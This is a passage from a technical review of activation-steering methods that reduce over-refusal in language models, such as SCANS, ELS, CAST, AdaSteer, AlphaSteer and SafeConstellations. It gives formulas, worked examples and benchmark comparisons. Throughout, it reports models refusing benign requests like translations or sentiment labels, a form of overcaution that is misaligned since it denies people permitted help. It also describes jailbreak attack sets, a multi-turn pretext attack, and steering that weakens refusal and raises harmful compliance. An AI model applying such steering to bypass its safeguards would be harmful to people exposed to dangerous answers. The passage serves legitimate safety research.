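The steered Vicuna-13B has exactly the same two XSTest rates as the steered Llama-2-7B, which could be a coincidence or a copying error.

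SCANS lowered the mean false refusal rate across the four models from 32.5% to 7.8% on XSTest and from 28.1% to 1.8% on OKTest. Cao and colleagues report these reductions as 24.7% and 26.3%, which are differences in percentage points. In relative terms, SCANS removed about three quarters of the false refusals on XSTest and 94% of those on OKTest.

Llama-2-7B had the largest drop in false refusals and also the largest loss of true refusals. With steering, it refused 23 of the 250 safe XSTest prompts instead of 145, but it answered 13 of the 200 unsafe ones instead of none. That increase is unlikely to be chance, since the 95% confidence intervals for the share of unsafe prompts answered are about 0% to 2% before steering and 4% to 11% after. With equal numbers of such safe and unsafe prompts, steering would add about 7.5 good answers for each harmful one.

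On AdvBench the same model answered only 3 of 456 harmful prompts, and Cao and colleagues conclude that SCANS has almost no influence on safety. The XSTest contrasts are a harder test. Both r and the gate's reference come from 64 harmful AdvBench prompts, which the remaining AdvBench prompts closely resemble. The harmful aims in AdvBench prompts are also explicit, whereas the gate has to distinguish an XSTest contrast from a safe prompt with nearly the same wording.

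When Cao and colleagues made the gate more lenient by raising its threshold T from 0.75 to 0.80, Llama-2-7B answered 58 of the unsafe XSTest prompts instead of 13. On AdvBench, the number of harmful answers rose only from 3 to 4, so testing on AdvBench alone would have missed a severe loss of safety.

Pushing some prompts towards refusal can also make a weakly protected model safer. On Malicious, another set of 100 harmful questions, Vicuna-7B refused 76% before steering and 98% after. On XSTest, steering cut Llama-3-8B's refusals of safe prompts from 13.6% to 4.0% and raised its refusals of unsafe prompts from 90% to 95.6%. Gemma-2-9B showed the same pattern. An edit that only weakens refusal has no obvious way to increase refusals of unsafe prompts.

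The gains from SCANS were smaller on harder prompts and on a larger model. Llama-2-7B still refused 60.2% of OR-Bench-Hard prompts, down from 91.1%, and Qwen1.5-32B's refusal rate on the safe XSTest prompts fell only from 18.8% to 14.4%. Vector ablation improved Llama-2-7B's result on OR-Bench-Hard by about 51 points, compared with 31 for SCANS, but its vector came from OR-Bench-Hard itself.

### When the gate is wrong

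If the gate classifies a harmful prompt as harmless, SCANS subtracts the refusal vector, which strongly pushes the model to answer a prompt it might have refused without steering. If the gate classifies a harmless prompt as harmful, SCANS adds the vector, and the model may refuse a question it would otherwise have answered. Either error can leave the user worse off than no steering would. A gate that steered harmless prompts away from refusal and left all others alone would avoid the new false refusals, but it would also lose the improvement seen in Vicuna-7B.

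Cao and colleagues measured the gate for Llama-2-7B on XSTest, which has 200 unsafe and 250 safe prompts. The gate flagged 95% of the harmful prompts (its recall), and 87.5% of the prompts it flagged were harmful (its precision). These rates imply that it missed 10 harmful prompts and flagged 27 harmless ones. On this one test set, it came close to GPT-4, which had a recall of 97% and a precision of 87.8%.

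The gate's errors account for most of the mistakes that remained after steering. The steered model answered 13 unsafe prompts and refused 23 safe ones, close to the 10 unsafe and 27 safe prompts that the gate misjudged. Better steering vectors would therefore improve results on XSTest only slightly unless the gate also improved.

The threshold determines how the errors divide between the two kinds. For Llama-2-7B, small changes had large effects:

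| Threshold T | Safe XSTest prompts refused | Unsafe XSTest prompts answered | TruthfulQA questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 58.0% | 0% | 5.1% |
| 0.80 | 3.6% | 29.0% | 0.1% |
| 0.75 | 9.2% | 6.5% | 0.8% |
| 0.70 | 33.2% | 0.5% | 5.7% |
| 0.65 | 46.0% | 0.5% | 10.5% |
| 0.60 | 65.2% | 0% | 25.2% |

At 0.60, steering made over-refusal worse. The model refused more safe XSTest prompts than it did without steering, and five times as many TruthfulQA questions.

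Cao and colleagues chose 0.75 because it did best on these same test sets, so the published results are probably somewhat better than a user would get on new prompts. For Vicuna-7B they also varied α by test set, using, for example, 3.5 on XSTest and 1.5 on AdvBench. This isn't possible in deployment, where prompts aren't labelled by benchmark.

The right threshold also depends on the prompts used to build the reference. *Just Enough Shifts* (2025) describes a reimplementation of SCANS for Llama-2-7B that kept T at 0.75 and α at 3.5 but took its harmful prompts from a different collection, HEx-PHI. The paper also lists layers 10 to 31 as the steering layers, whereas Cao and colleagues use that range only for the gate. If the reimplementation did steer all of those layers, it tested a rather different method.

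### Comparison with vector ablation

Wang and colleagues compared SCANS with their own method on Llama-2-7B, but they copied the SCANS figures from its paper instead of running it again. They also used WildGuard and two human annotators to evaluate their own method's replies, while the SCANS figures are based mainly on string matching.

| Llama-2-7B after steering | SCANS | Vector ablation |
|---|---|---|
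| Safe XSTest prompts answered | 91.8% | 85.2% |
| Unsafe XSTest prompts answered | 6.5% | 0% |
| MMLU accuracy | 40.5% | 47.2% |
| Increase in perplexity | 1.56 | 0.1 |

The 91.8% is probably an error, because a refusal rate of 9.2% leaves 90.8%. The 85.2% for vector ablation is much higher than the 42.4% in the earlier test of the same method, but that test used only 66 XSTest prompts, which Wang and colleagues chose because Llama-2-7B was especially likely to refuse them.

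With the corrected figure, SCANS answers 14 more of the 250 safe prompts than vector ablation does, but also 13 more of the 200 unsafe ones, which is a poor trade-off wherever harmful prompts are common. At a stricter threshold (T = 0.70), SCANS answers only one unsafe prompt, but it also answers only 66.8% of the safe ones, well below vector ablation's 85.2%. Vector ablation answers no unsafe prompts on this test, but Wang and colleagues found that it raised harmful compliance from 1.6% to 5.4% on their own harmful test set, with WildGuard as the judge.

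The gap in general ability is easier to trust, because both papers report nearly the same accuracy for the unsteered model. SCANS lowered Llama-2-7B's MMLU accuracy by 6.7 points, more than the "within 5%" that Cao and colleagues state for their smaller models, while vector ablation lowered it by 0.4. The drop is probably larger with SCANS because it steers every prompt, including exam questions. But Llama-2-7B also had the largest drop of the models tested with SCANS. Vicuna-7B lost 3.1 points and each of the 13B models lost less than one, so the comparison probably overstates the damage to larger models.

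The two groups also disagree about overhead. Cao and colleagues claim in their introduction that SCANS adds nothing to inference time, while Wang and colleagues list both time and memory as increasing, without giving amounts. Both increased slightly in the SCANS paper's measurements, where Llama-2-7B slowed from 40.60 to 39.62 tokens per second, about 2.4%, and used 1.3% more memory.

The gate has to process the prompt and the appended "Sure" before steering can start, so an average speed may understate the delay before a reply begins. This matters most when the prompt is a long document and the answer is short. Vector ablation doesn't add this delay when it is built into the weights.

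## Steering that adapts to each prompt

SCANS classifies a prompt once and then shifts its activations by a fixed amount in one of two directions. In later methods, the size or direction of the shift depends on the activation itself. The main one designed to reduce over-refusal is Energy Landscape Steering (ELS), which Jiang and colleagues presented at the 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. ELS uses a small separate network to score the model's activations as the model generates text, and shifts badly scoring activations to improve their scores.

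One example is the question of how to whittle a knife from a piece of wood. Llama-3.1-8B treated this as a request to make a weapon and refused. With ELS, it explained how to choose the wood and carve the blade. The model refused to explain how to hack into someone's email account both with and without ELS.

### Sorting activations into good and bad

Jiang and colleagues ran each model on 1,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful prompts from CARES, a collection of medical safety prompts, and recorded its activations while it replied. They then sorted the activations by whether the reply suited the prompt:

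| | Model answers | Model refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompt | Good | Bad (false refusal) |
| Harmful prompt | Bad (harmful compliance) | Good (true refusal) |

A refusal can therefore be right or wrong depending on the prompt, so the network has to distinguish the activations of a model refusing a harmful prompt from those of a model refusing a harmless one. SCANS relies on a similar difference but detects it before the reply starts, whereas ELS has to detect it in the tokens of the reply.

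The accuracy of the sorting depends on its labels, which are assigned by matching replies against a list of refusal phrases. Every token in a reply gets the same label, so if a model says "I'm sorry" and then helps, the helpful part is labelled as refusal too. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that labelling each sentence would capture such mixed replies better. They also use string matching to score the compliance tests, so a network that only learned to steer the model away from the listed phrases would appear to reduce over-refusal.

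The labels on the prompts may be unreliable as well. The paper's appendix gives one example of a training prompt labeled harmless, and it asks how to infiltrate a network and distribute patients' private health information. Unless this is a misprint, the training data included at least one plainly harmful request for which refusing counted as a mistake.

The appendix also contradicts the main text in two places. It describes recording only the last token of each sequence instead of every token in the reply, and its pseudocode puts all refusals in the bad set, including justified ones. A network trained that way should push the model to answer harmful prompts. The test results don't show this, so Jiang and colleagues probably used the four-way sorting, but anyone reproducing the method would still have to check the code.

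### Learning the energy

The network takes an activation h and returns a single number E(h), called its energy. Training should give good activations low energy and bad ones high energy. Each training step compares one good activation h⁺ with N bad ones, h₁⁻ to h_N⁻, using the loss

L = −log [ exp(−E(h⁺)/τ) / ( exp(−E(h⁺)/τ) + Σ exp(−E(hᵢ⁻)/τ) ) ]

where the sum runs over the bad activations and τ is a constant, here 0.1. The fraction approaches 1, and the loss approaches zero, when the good activation has much lower energy than all the bad ones. With a single bad activation the loss simplifies to

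L = log(1 + exp(−(E(h⁻) − E(h⁺))/τ))

If the two energies are equal, the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. The loss falls to 0.31 if the bad activation's energy is 0.1 higher, and to 0.05 if it is 0.3 higher.

Jiang and colleagues trained one such network for every layer of the language model and steered the layers whose networks best separated good from bad activations on held-out data. For Llama-3.1-8B, they chose 15 of the 32 layers. Steering only layers 11 to 21 worked nearly as well, and it worked better than steering only the early or late layers. This fits the SCANS finding that middle layers matter most.

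### Moving down the energy gradient

While the model generates a reply, ELS changes the current token's activation by

h′ = h − η ∇E(h)

The energy rises fastest along the gradient ∇E(h), so subtracting the gradient moves the activation towards lower energy. The coefficient η scales the step. The model then continues from h′ to generate the next token.

Take an invented activation with one dimension and the energy E(h) = (h − 1)², which is lowest at h = 1. Its gradient is 2(h − 1). A bad activation at h = 3 has an energy of 4 and a gradient of 4. With η = 0.1, the first step gives

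h′ = 3 − 0.1 × 4 = 2.6

and the energy falls to 2.56. Two more steps bring the activation to about 2.02 and the energy to 1.05. Three steps with η = 0.1 is the setting that Jiang and colleagues used for Llama-3.1-8B. An activation that starts at 1.1, close to the minimum, has a gradient of only 0.2 and moves to 1.08 in the first step. This is their explanation for why ELS should hardly affect ordinary questions: the model's activations are already in a low-energy region, so the steps are tiny.

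The loss doesn't guarantee this, however. It depends only on differences in energy, and a straight line such as E(h) = 2h can also give good activations lower energy than bad ones. The gradient of that line is 2 everywhere, so each step would move every activation by 0.2, whether good or bad. ELS would then do the same as adding a fixed steering vector. Whether it leaves ordinary prompts alone depends on the shape of the energy function the network learns, so the tests of general ability are better evidence than the theory.

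Jiang and colleagues prove that a step lowers the energy if the step size η is below 2 divided by the largest curvature at that point, ignoring higher-order terms. In the example the curvature is 2, so η has to be below 1. With η = 1.1, the first step would overshoot from 3 to −1.4, where the energy is higher, at 5.76. They tuned the number of steps per token (3 to 12) and η (0.1 to 1.0) separately for each model. The proof doesn't show that the reply improves, because a lower energy only means that the small network rates the activation as better, and the network can be wrong.

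### Three methods built mainly to strengthen refusal

Jiang and colleagues compared ELS with vector ablation and three adaptive methods. Those three were designed mainly to make models refuse harmful prompts more often, although two can also push models towards compliance.

**CAST** (Conditional Activation Steering) adds a steering vector v only when the activation matches a second vector c, the condition vector. In Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, the rule is

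h′ = h + αv if sim(h, proj h) > θ, and h′ = h otherwise

where proj h is the projection of h onto c and sim is the cosine similarity. With h = (3, 4) and c = (1, 0), the projection is (3, 0) and the similarity is 3/5 = 0.6, so a threshold θ of 0.5 would trigger steering. A search over the training data picks the layer, the threshold and whether steering should start above or below it.

To make a model refuse harmful prompts, Lee and colleagues derived c from 4,050 machine-written harmful prompts and as many ordinary instructions, and used a refusal vector for v. In Hermes 2 Pro, a model with little safety training, this raised the refusal rate from 19.3% to 83.3% on harmful prompts and only from 1.0% to 2.4% on harmless ones. The harmless prompts were ordinary instructions, so the result provides little evidence about borderline prompts. Lee and colleagues also showed that reversing the sign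 of v removes refusals for a chosen category, which makes CAST usable against over-refusal.

**AdaSteer** varies the strength of the steering. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AdaSteer*, use the rule

h′ = h + λᵣvᵣ + λ꜀v꜀

and compute both strengths from the activation's position along two directions. The rejection direction is the mean activation on harmful prompts that the model refuses minus the mean on harmful prompts that it answers. The harmfulness direction is the mean on harmless prompts that it answers minus the same second mean, so despite its name it points towards harmlessness.

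To set λᵣ, they took harmful prompts that the model answered and recorded how much steering each one needed before the model refused. They then fitted a line that predicts this strength from the prompt's position along the rejection direction. To set λ꜀, they took falsely refused prompts from OR-Bench, recorded how much steering each one needed before the model answered, and fitted a line using the position along the harmfulness direction. The vector v꜀ is the harmfulness direction projected onto the rejection direction, so both terms move the activation along the same line. The prompt's position along the harmfulness direction affects only how far the activation moves and which way.

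On Llama-3.1-8B, AdaSteer blocked an average of 92% of adversarial prompts across seven kinds of attack, compared with 45% without steering. (The paper reports an average of 38% for the unsteered model, which doesn't match its figures for the seven attacks.) Average compliance on XSTest and OKTest rose from 94.4% to 97.9%. It also rose for Gemma-2-9B, from 86.3% to 92.8%, but fell for Qwen2.5-7B, from 95.0% to 91.1%.

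**AlphaSteer** computes a different steering vector for each activation. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, multiply the activation by a learned matrix Δ:

h′ = h + λΔh

They want Δh to be zero on benign prompts and equal to the refusal vector r on malicious ones. The first condition holds if every row of Δ is at right angles to all benign activations. The vectors with this property form the null space of the benign activations. If P is the matrix that projects onto the null space, then any matrix of the form Δ = MP satisfies the condition, and they choose M to minimise

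‖M P H − R‖ + α‖M P‖

The columns of H are malicious activations, every column of R is r, and the second term keeps the matrix small.

Suppose all benign activations lie along the first axis of a two-dimensional space, like (3, 0), and a malicious prompt has the activation (2, 4). Then P keeps only the second coordinate. If r = (−4, 8), the matrix Δ can map a second coordinate of 4 to r. The benign activation's second coordinate is 0, so steering doesn't change it. A borderline prompt at (3, 1) lies slightly outside the benign group, so it gets a quarter of r, which pushes it towards refusal. Real benign activations vary a little in nearly every direction, so Sheng and colleagues treat the directions with the least variation as the null space, and the push on benign prompts is small but not zero.

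In Sheng and colleagues' own tests, AlphaSteer raised the share of adversarial prompts that Llama-3.1-8B refused from about half to over 90%, while compliance on the safe XSTest prompts fell from 92.4% to 91.2%. Compliance also fell by 1.6 points in Qwen2.5-7B and 2.8 in Gemma-2-9B. By comparison, adding the refusal vector to every prompt cut Llama's compliance to 4%. The constraint prevents most new false refusals, but it can't correct existing ones, because a harmless prompt whose activation stays the same gets the same refusal as before. Reducing over-refusal with AlphaSteer would require training it to steer away from refusal. Sheng and colleagues mention that someone could train it towards −r, but as a risk of misuse.

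### The comparison on Llama-3.1-8B

The table's first column shows compliance on OR-Bench-Hard, and the next two show harmful compliance on JailbreakBench and on a larger set of 512 harmful prompts. The last two show accuracy on tests of general ability. All figures are percentages.

| Method | OR-Bench-Hard | JailbreakBench | Larger harmful set | MMLU | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 57.3 | 10.0 | 10.7 | 68.1 | 31.8 |
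| ELS | 82.6 | 10.0 | 9.4 | 68.1 | 31.6 |
| AdaSteer | 81.1 | 13.0 | 13.5 | 66.0 | 27.8 |
| AlphaSteer | 77.3 | 11.0 | 11.1 | 66.7 | 28.6 |
| Vector ablation | 76.6 | 11.0 | 14.6 | 67.7 | 30.2 |
| CAST | 70.3 | 12.0 | 10.9 | 67.3 | 30.6 |

ELS has the best result of the five steering methods in every column, but its lead over AdaSteer on borderline prompts is negligible. On the 264 prompts that Jiang and colleagues list for OR-Bench-Hard, the rates correspond to 218 answers with ELS and 214 with AdaSteer. The difference is clearer on the larger harmful set, where the model answered 48 prompts with ELS and 69 with AdaSteer. AdaSteer may have had an advantage on OR-Bench-Hard because its fitting data included falsely refused OR-Bench prompts, while the ELS network learned from medical prompts.

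ELS reduced the number of harmful answers from 55 without steering to 48, but a drop this small could be chance. If the two runs are treated as separate samples, the data are compatible with a true increase of up to about 2.3 percentage points. Even with that increase, ELS would recover 11 answers to borderline prompts for each harmful answer it added, assuming equal numbers of borderline and harmful prompts. The measured ratios are about 5 to 1 for vector ablation, 8.5 to 1 for AdaSteer, 50 to 1 for AlphaSteer and 65 to 1 for CAST. However, the AlphaSteer ratio is based on only two extra harmful answers, and the CAST ratio on only one.

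The comparison is harder to interpret for the other methods, because Jiang and colleagues, who invented ELS, ran them and don't explain how they configured them. CAST and AlphaSteer normally push harmful prompts towards refusal, but here both slightly increased harmful compliance. AlphaSteer also raised compliance on safe XSTest prompts from 85.2% to 96.0%, although it lowered compliance on them in its inventors' own test. Jiang and colleagues must have adapted the methods in some way, perhaps by reversing the refusal vector. The table therefore compares ELS, which they tuned for each model, with versions of the other methods that nobody else has described.

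Some of the figures also can't come from the test sets listed in the paper. With 250 safe XSTest prompts, every rate should be a multiple of 0.4%, but the rate for vector ablation is 93.9%. That matches 62 of 66 prompts, and Wang and colleagues used a 66-prompt subset of XSTest when they introduced vector ablation. Similarly, 76.6% on OR-Bench-Hard matches 98 of 128 prompts but no whole number out of 264. Jiang and colleagues may have copied these results from the earlier study, in which case the methods weren't all tested on the same prompts.

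ELS's gain on XSTest is probably also smaller than it looks. In the main comparison, it raised compliance from 85.2% to 97.6%. But elsewhere in the same paper the unsteered model answers 94.0% of the safe prompts, and two other groups measured 92.4% and 93.6%, with GPT-4o as the judge. From those baselines, the improvement would be about 4 to 5 points instead of 12.

### Llama-2 and Qwen3

Because the other models differ greatly in how much they over-refuse, their results show where ELS is useful better than those of Llama-3.1-8B alone. The last column lists the rival with the highest compliance on OR-Bench-Hard, its compliance rate there, and its harmful compliance on the 512 prompts.

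| Model | OR-Bench-Hard, ELS | JailbreakBench, ELS | Larger harmful set, ELS | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 14.8 → 78.4 | 3 → 3 | 1.6 → 2.5 | AdaSteer: 75.7 / 5.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 95.5 → 97.2 | 49 → 43 | 61.5 → 54.7 | CAST: 96.2 / 63.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.0 → 80.6 | 12 → 11 | 28.3 → 23.9 | AlphaSteer: 80.3 / 29.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 81.1 → 84.8 | 14 → 10 | 20.1 → 18.9 | AlphaSteer: 84.1 / 22.8 |

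Llama-2-7B, which over-refuses most, gained over 60 points on OR-Bench-Hard. It also answered 13 of the 512 harmful prompts, up from 8. If benign and harmful prompts were equally common, steering would recover about 65 answers to benign prompts for each additional answer to a harmful one, but five extra harmful answers are too few to estimate this ratio precisely.

Qwen3-1.7B has the opposite problem of refusing too little. Before steering, it answered 95.5% of the borderline prompts in OR-Bench-Hard, but also about half of JailbreakBench and 61.5% of the larger harmful set. Its high OR-Bench-Hard score therefore reflects a general tendency to answer, and it left at most 4.5 points to gain. ELS was useful on the harmful prompts, where it cut the number of answers from 315 to 280. ELS can push towards refusal as well as away from it because its bad set also includes harmful compliance. The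 steered model still answered more than half of the harmful prompts, so ELS doesn't replace safety training. A safety-focused system prompt cut harmful compliance much further, to 33%, but compliance on OR-Bench-Hard fell to 54.2%.

In the two larger Qwen3 models, ELS and AlphaSteer were less than one point apart on borderline prompts. ELS did better on the larger harmful set, by 6.0 points in the 8B model and 3.9 in the 14B model.

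### Whether gates work outside their training data

A gate that works on safety benchmarks may misclassify prompts on a subject that was absent from its training data. *ALTSTEER* (2026) reports that, on Llama-3.1-8B, CAST's threshold rule classified many maths problems as prompts to steer. Accuracy fell from 31.8% to 1.4% on MATH and from 74.6% to 0.4% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Sheng and colleagues independently found that CAST scored zero on both benchmarks in all three models they tested, which they attribute to the rule misclassifying maths problems as malicious prompts.

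In the comparison by Jiang and colleagues, CAST lowered MATH accuracy on the same model only from 31.8% to 30.6%, which is the strongest sign that they used a different version of CAST. A better threshold could explain the smaller drop. A reversed steering vector could also explain it, because when the gate wrongly activates on a maths question, steering towards an answer does less damage than steering towards a refusal.

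AdaSteer transferred well to Llama-3.1-8B but badly to Qwen2.5-7B. In the *ALTSTEER* tests, it barely affected Llama's maths but cut Qwen's accuracy from 47.2% to 13.6% on MATH and from 82.9% to 7.4% on GSM8K. It also reduced Qwen's refusals of plainly harmful JailbreakBench prompts from 95% to 71%. A method that adjusts its strength to each prompt can therefore both worsen answers to benign prompts and weaken refusal of harmful ones when its fitted lines don't suit the input.

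The gate in ALTSTEER takes the cosine similarity between a prompt's activation and the refusal direction at the last token of the chat template, averages it over all layers, and steers if the average is above zero. On a mixture of harmful and benign prompts, the gate for Llama-3.1-8B flagged 76.5% of the harmful ones, and 95.9% of the prompts it flagged were harmful. Accuracy on both maths benchmarks stayed within about one point of the unsteered models.

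That stability depends on the gate's design. When the gate used a single layer in Qwen2.5-7B, it flagged nearly every prompt, and only 39.4% of the flagged prompts were harmful. When it used all layers, lowering the threshold from 0 to −0.1 cut its overall accuracy in that model from 92.0% to 44.1%. Earlier conversation had less effect. The gate for Llama-3.1-8B fired on 89.5% of harmful requests that followed a benign question on a related topic, compared with 93.0% without the earlier question.

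This kind of gate is of limited use against over-refusal because it detects that the model is inclined to refuse, whether or not the refusal is justified. It therefore did not raise compliance on the safe XSTest prompts, which stayed at 93.6% in Llama-3.1-8B and fell from 96.8% to 95.2% in Qwen2.5-7B.

ALTSTEER changes the form of a refusal. It pushes the model towards refusing at the start of the reply and then increasingly towards an explanation and a safe alternative. On harmful prompts, the share of Llama-3.1-8B's replies that offered a safe alternative rose from 22.4% to 61.1%, but the share that offered an alternative and also revealed harmful information rose from about 2% to 13%. Someone whose harmless question is refused might still get some useful information this way, although the tests of alternatives used only harmful prompts.

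ELS has no separate gate, but its network could fail on unfamiliar material in the same way. The results so far are encouraging. A network trained on medical prompts worked on the general ones in OR-Bench-Hard and left maths performance almost unchanged. Jiang and colleagues also retrained it on 2,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection that includes adversarial prompts. Llama-3.1-8B then answered 83.7% of OR-Bench-Hard and 10.7% of the larger harmful set, the same harmful share as without steering. MMLU accuracy fell by 1.4 points, whereas it hadn't fallen with the medical data. The gain on borderline prompts therefore doesn't depend on one particular collection, but the evidence comes from only two. Jiang and colleagues also list the fixed training data as a limitation against new kinds of attack.

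### Adversarial prompts

Jiang and colleagues tested ELS on four collections of adversarial prompts and compared it with fine-tuned versions of the same model. They measured the attack success rate, which is the share of these prompts that get a harmful answer. The fine-tuned version that did best on average combined ordinary fine-tuning with self-play, in which an attacking model and a defending model train against each other.

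| Llama-3.1-8B, attack success rate | No steering | ELS | Self-play and fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest | 22.3% | 21.9% | 13.8% |
| HarmBench | 65.4% | 28.9% | 22.1% |
| WildJailbreak | 67.5% | 20.7% | 24.0% |
| DAN | 53.3% | 37.2% | 39.6% |
| Unweighted average | 52.1% | 27.2% | 24.9% |

Fine-tuning gave slightly better protection on average, but it lowered MMLU accuracy from 68.0% to 62.3% and compliance on safe XSTest prompts from 94.0% to 92.0%. ELS left MMLU unchanged and raised XSTest compliance to 97.6%. If these results hold up, ELS reduced both over-refusal and vulnerability to attack, which an edit that only weakens refusal could not do. The benefit was uneven, with almost no change on WildGuardTest. The DAN comparison is doubtful because 29 successes out of the 78 listed prompts would give the 37.2% reported for ELS, but no whole number out of 78 gives the 53.3%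 reported for the unsteered model, so the two rates may come from different sets.

Jiang and colleagues also tested attacks spread over several turns. In one example, a user posing as a journalist first asks about insensitive language in general and by the third message requests specific demeaning phrases about disabled people. They used 50 harmful aims from HarmBench, with ten attack plans per aim and three turns per attack. ELS had the lowest overall attack success rate of the methods compared. They plotted the rates but did not state the percentages.

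They describe this as a test of whether attacks transfer, which suggests that the attacks weren't optimised against the steered model. An attacker who could adapt each message to the model's replies might succeed more often. In a second test, GPT-4o mini scored how well the models recognised unsafe content in 60 conversations, and ELS again did well. This is weaker evidence about safety, because a model can recognise a risk and still give the harmful answer.

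### Running cost

On Llama-3.1-8B, ELS increased the average time per prompt from 1.60 to 1.65 seconds, or about 3%. The other steering methods took between 1.76 and 1.81 seconds. The timing used harmful prompts, most of which the model refuses, and refusals tend to be short. The overhead may differ for long answers, because ELS repeats its work for every token the model generates.

The overhead also depends on the settings. Llama-3.1-8B needs three steps in each of 15 layers, or 45 gradient calculations per token. Llama-2-7B needs 12 steps in each of 12 layers, or 144, and Jiang and colleagues didn't report how long this takes. They found no increase in peak memory, although the networks for Llama-3.1-8B's 15 steered layers have around 180 million parameters, about 2% as many as the model itself. Each new language model also needs its own networks and search for settings. Jiang and colleagues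 say that retraining the networks takes minutes once the settings are known.

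## Steering by task

Translation services and content moderators often handle text that would be alarming as a request to a chatbot. A model may refuse to translate a question about making chlorine gas, or to say whether "How to kill a person?" has a positive or negative tone. In the second case, the user wants only a one-word label. Steering by task therefore depends on what the user wants done with the text, as well as on how dangerous the text looks.

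Refusal rates depend heavily on the task. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, put harmless, sensitive and harmful texts into twelve kinds of instruction and gave the resulting 3,725 prompts to Llama-3.1-8B. Among the prompts they counted as benign, the model refused 36.7% of requests for a translation, 27.7% of requests for sentiment and 24.0% of requests for keywords. It refused 1.6% of requests to label each word's part of speech and none of the requests to decrypt the text.

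### False refusals inside task clusters

To see why, Maskey and colleagues analysed the activations for a smaller set of 270 prompts covering five tasks. GPT-4o classified the replies. The main analysis uses 25 true refusals and 48 false ones. Of the false refusals, 28 were in translation and 20 in sentiment analysis. The other tasks produced none.

Consistent with what Arditi and colleagues had found, the true-refusal directions computed separately for each task were nearly identical in the middle layers, and ablating one shared direction cut the refusal rate on harmful prompts from 68% to 20%.

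The activations of falsely refused prompts followed a different pattern. In the middle layers, activations grouped mainly by task, and the refused prompts lay among the answered prompts of the same task. One way to measure such grouping is the silhouette score. If a is a prompt's average distance to its own group and b its average distance to the nearest other group, the score is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

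A score of 1 means complete separation, and 0 means that a prompt is as close to the other group as to its own. The average score between tasks peaked at 0.454 in Llama. In an earlier analysis by the same researchers, the score for separating answered from refused prompts within one task was at most about 0.16, so those two groups overlapped heavily.

This affects how one should compute a false-refusal vector. In an invented example, the mean activation is (10, 0) for answered translation prompts, (10, 1) for refused translation prompts and (0, 0) for answered decryption prompts. The model never refuses decryption. Within translation, the difference between refused and answered prompts is (0, 1). If one pools equal numbers of answered prompts from both tasks, their mean is (5, 0) and the difference becomes (5, 1). Most of that vector encodes the difference between translation and decryption,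 so ablating it would mainly remove information about the task.

Maskey and colleagues also compared their pooled false-refusal direction with the ordinary refusal direction and found a cosine similarity of about 0.47. Ablating the refusal direction would leave √(1 − 0.47²), or 88%, of the length of the average difference between refused and answered benign prompts. This fits their finding that such ablation only partly corrects false refusals, although the length of the remaining difference doesn't determine how strongly it affects later layers.

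They also report that activations for false refusals vary along more dimensions than those for true refusals. Throughout the middle layers, false refusals needed more principal components, the directions of greatest variation, to account for 80% of the variance. The unequal sample sizes could explain part of this difference, because 25 activations can vary in at most 24 directions around their mean, while 48 can vary in up to 47.

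The larger set of prompts made it possible to test two other models. The table shows how much of each model's set of task directions a single best direction captures.

| Model | True refusal | False refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.7% | 46.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.9% | 74.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 73.5% | 67.3% |

In Qwen and Gemma, one direction summarises false refusals nearly as well as true ones. The two kinds of refusal also overlapped more than in the first analysis, with a cosine similarity of 0.67 in Llama and 0.90 in Gemma. Clustering by task appeared in all three models, but only the Llama results strongly support the claim that false refusals lack a common direction.

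### How SafeConstellations works

*SafeConstellations* (Maskey, Yadav and colleagues, 2025) presents a steering method that uses these task clusters. It is designed for applications that repeatedly send a model the same few kinds of task. An engineer first runs the model on labelled examples and stores averages, which the method then uses for each new prompt.

For each task and layer, the store holds two centroids, or mean activations. Centroid a is the mean over prompts that the model answered acceptably, and b is the mean over prompts that it falsely refused. The steering vector v = a − b points from refusal towards an answer. Since both groups of prompts share the same task, differences between tasks do not affect v.

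Some layers separate the groups better than others. Maskey and colleagues score each layer by

distance between the centroids / (spread of answered group + spread of refused group)

and keep the best five. If the centroids are 2 apart and the spreads are 1 and 1.5, the score is 0.8. For translation in Llama-3.1-8B, the method kept layers 14, 15, 18 and 20 and the final layer.

When a prompt arrives, the method tries to identify its task. It compares the activation h with the centroids of every stored task and computes

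score = average over layers of [cos(h, a) − cos(h, b)]

The method selects the task with the highest score. It steers the model only if that score is at least 0.85 and the developer has listed the task as benign.

The published formula can't be exactly the one used in the experiments. A prompt that the model is about to refuse should lie closer to the refused centroid, which would make the score negative and stop the steering, yet the method corrected many refusals. A working detector would have to measure how closely the prompt matches the task as a whole.

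The method next chooses up to four of the stored layers, preferring those where h is far from the answered centroid relative to its distance from the refused one. At each chosen layer it applies

h′ = h + λ v̂

where v̂ is v scaled to length 1. The strength λ is the product of a base value of 0.3, the confidence in the task, a factor between 0.8 and 1.2 that grows with depth, and 1 − A. The alignment A is

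A = (cos(h, a) − cos(h, b) + 2) / 4

Suppose the centroids are a = (4, 3) and b = (3, 4), and h = (0, 5). The cosine similarities of h to a and b are 0.6 and 0.8, so A = 0.45. With a confidence of 0.9 and a depth factor of 1, the strength is 0.3 × 0.55 × 0.9 × 1, or about 0.15. If h were equally similar to both centroids, A would be 0.5 and the strength would be about 0.14. The scaling therefore adapts very little to each prompt when the centroids are close together.

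### Results on Llama and Qwen

The benchmark has 1,047 prompts, with a quarter set aside for testing. On 270 test prompts, Llama-3.1-8B falsely refused 48 before steering and 13 after, a drop of 73%. For Qwen1.5-7B, the number fell 64%, from 22 to 8. Maskey and colleagues also tested Llama with parts of the method removed one at a time. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

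| Version | False refusals left | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 48 | 46.6% |
| Full method | 13 | 46.6% |
| Task vectors, final layer only | 16 | 46.6% |
| Task vectors, late layers only | 17 | 46.6% |
| Task vectors, no alignment scaling | 18 | 46.6% |
| No task vectors, strong steering | 19 | 43.7% |
| No task vectors, ordinary steering | 45 | 39.2% |

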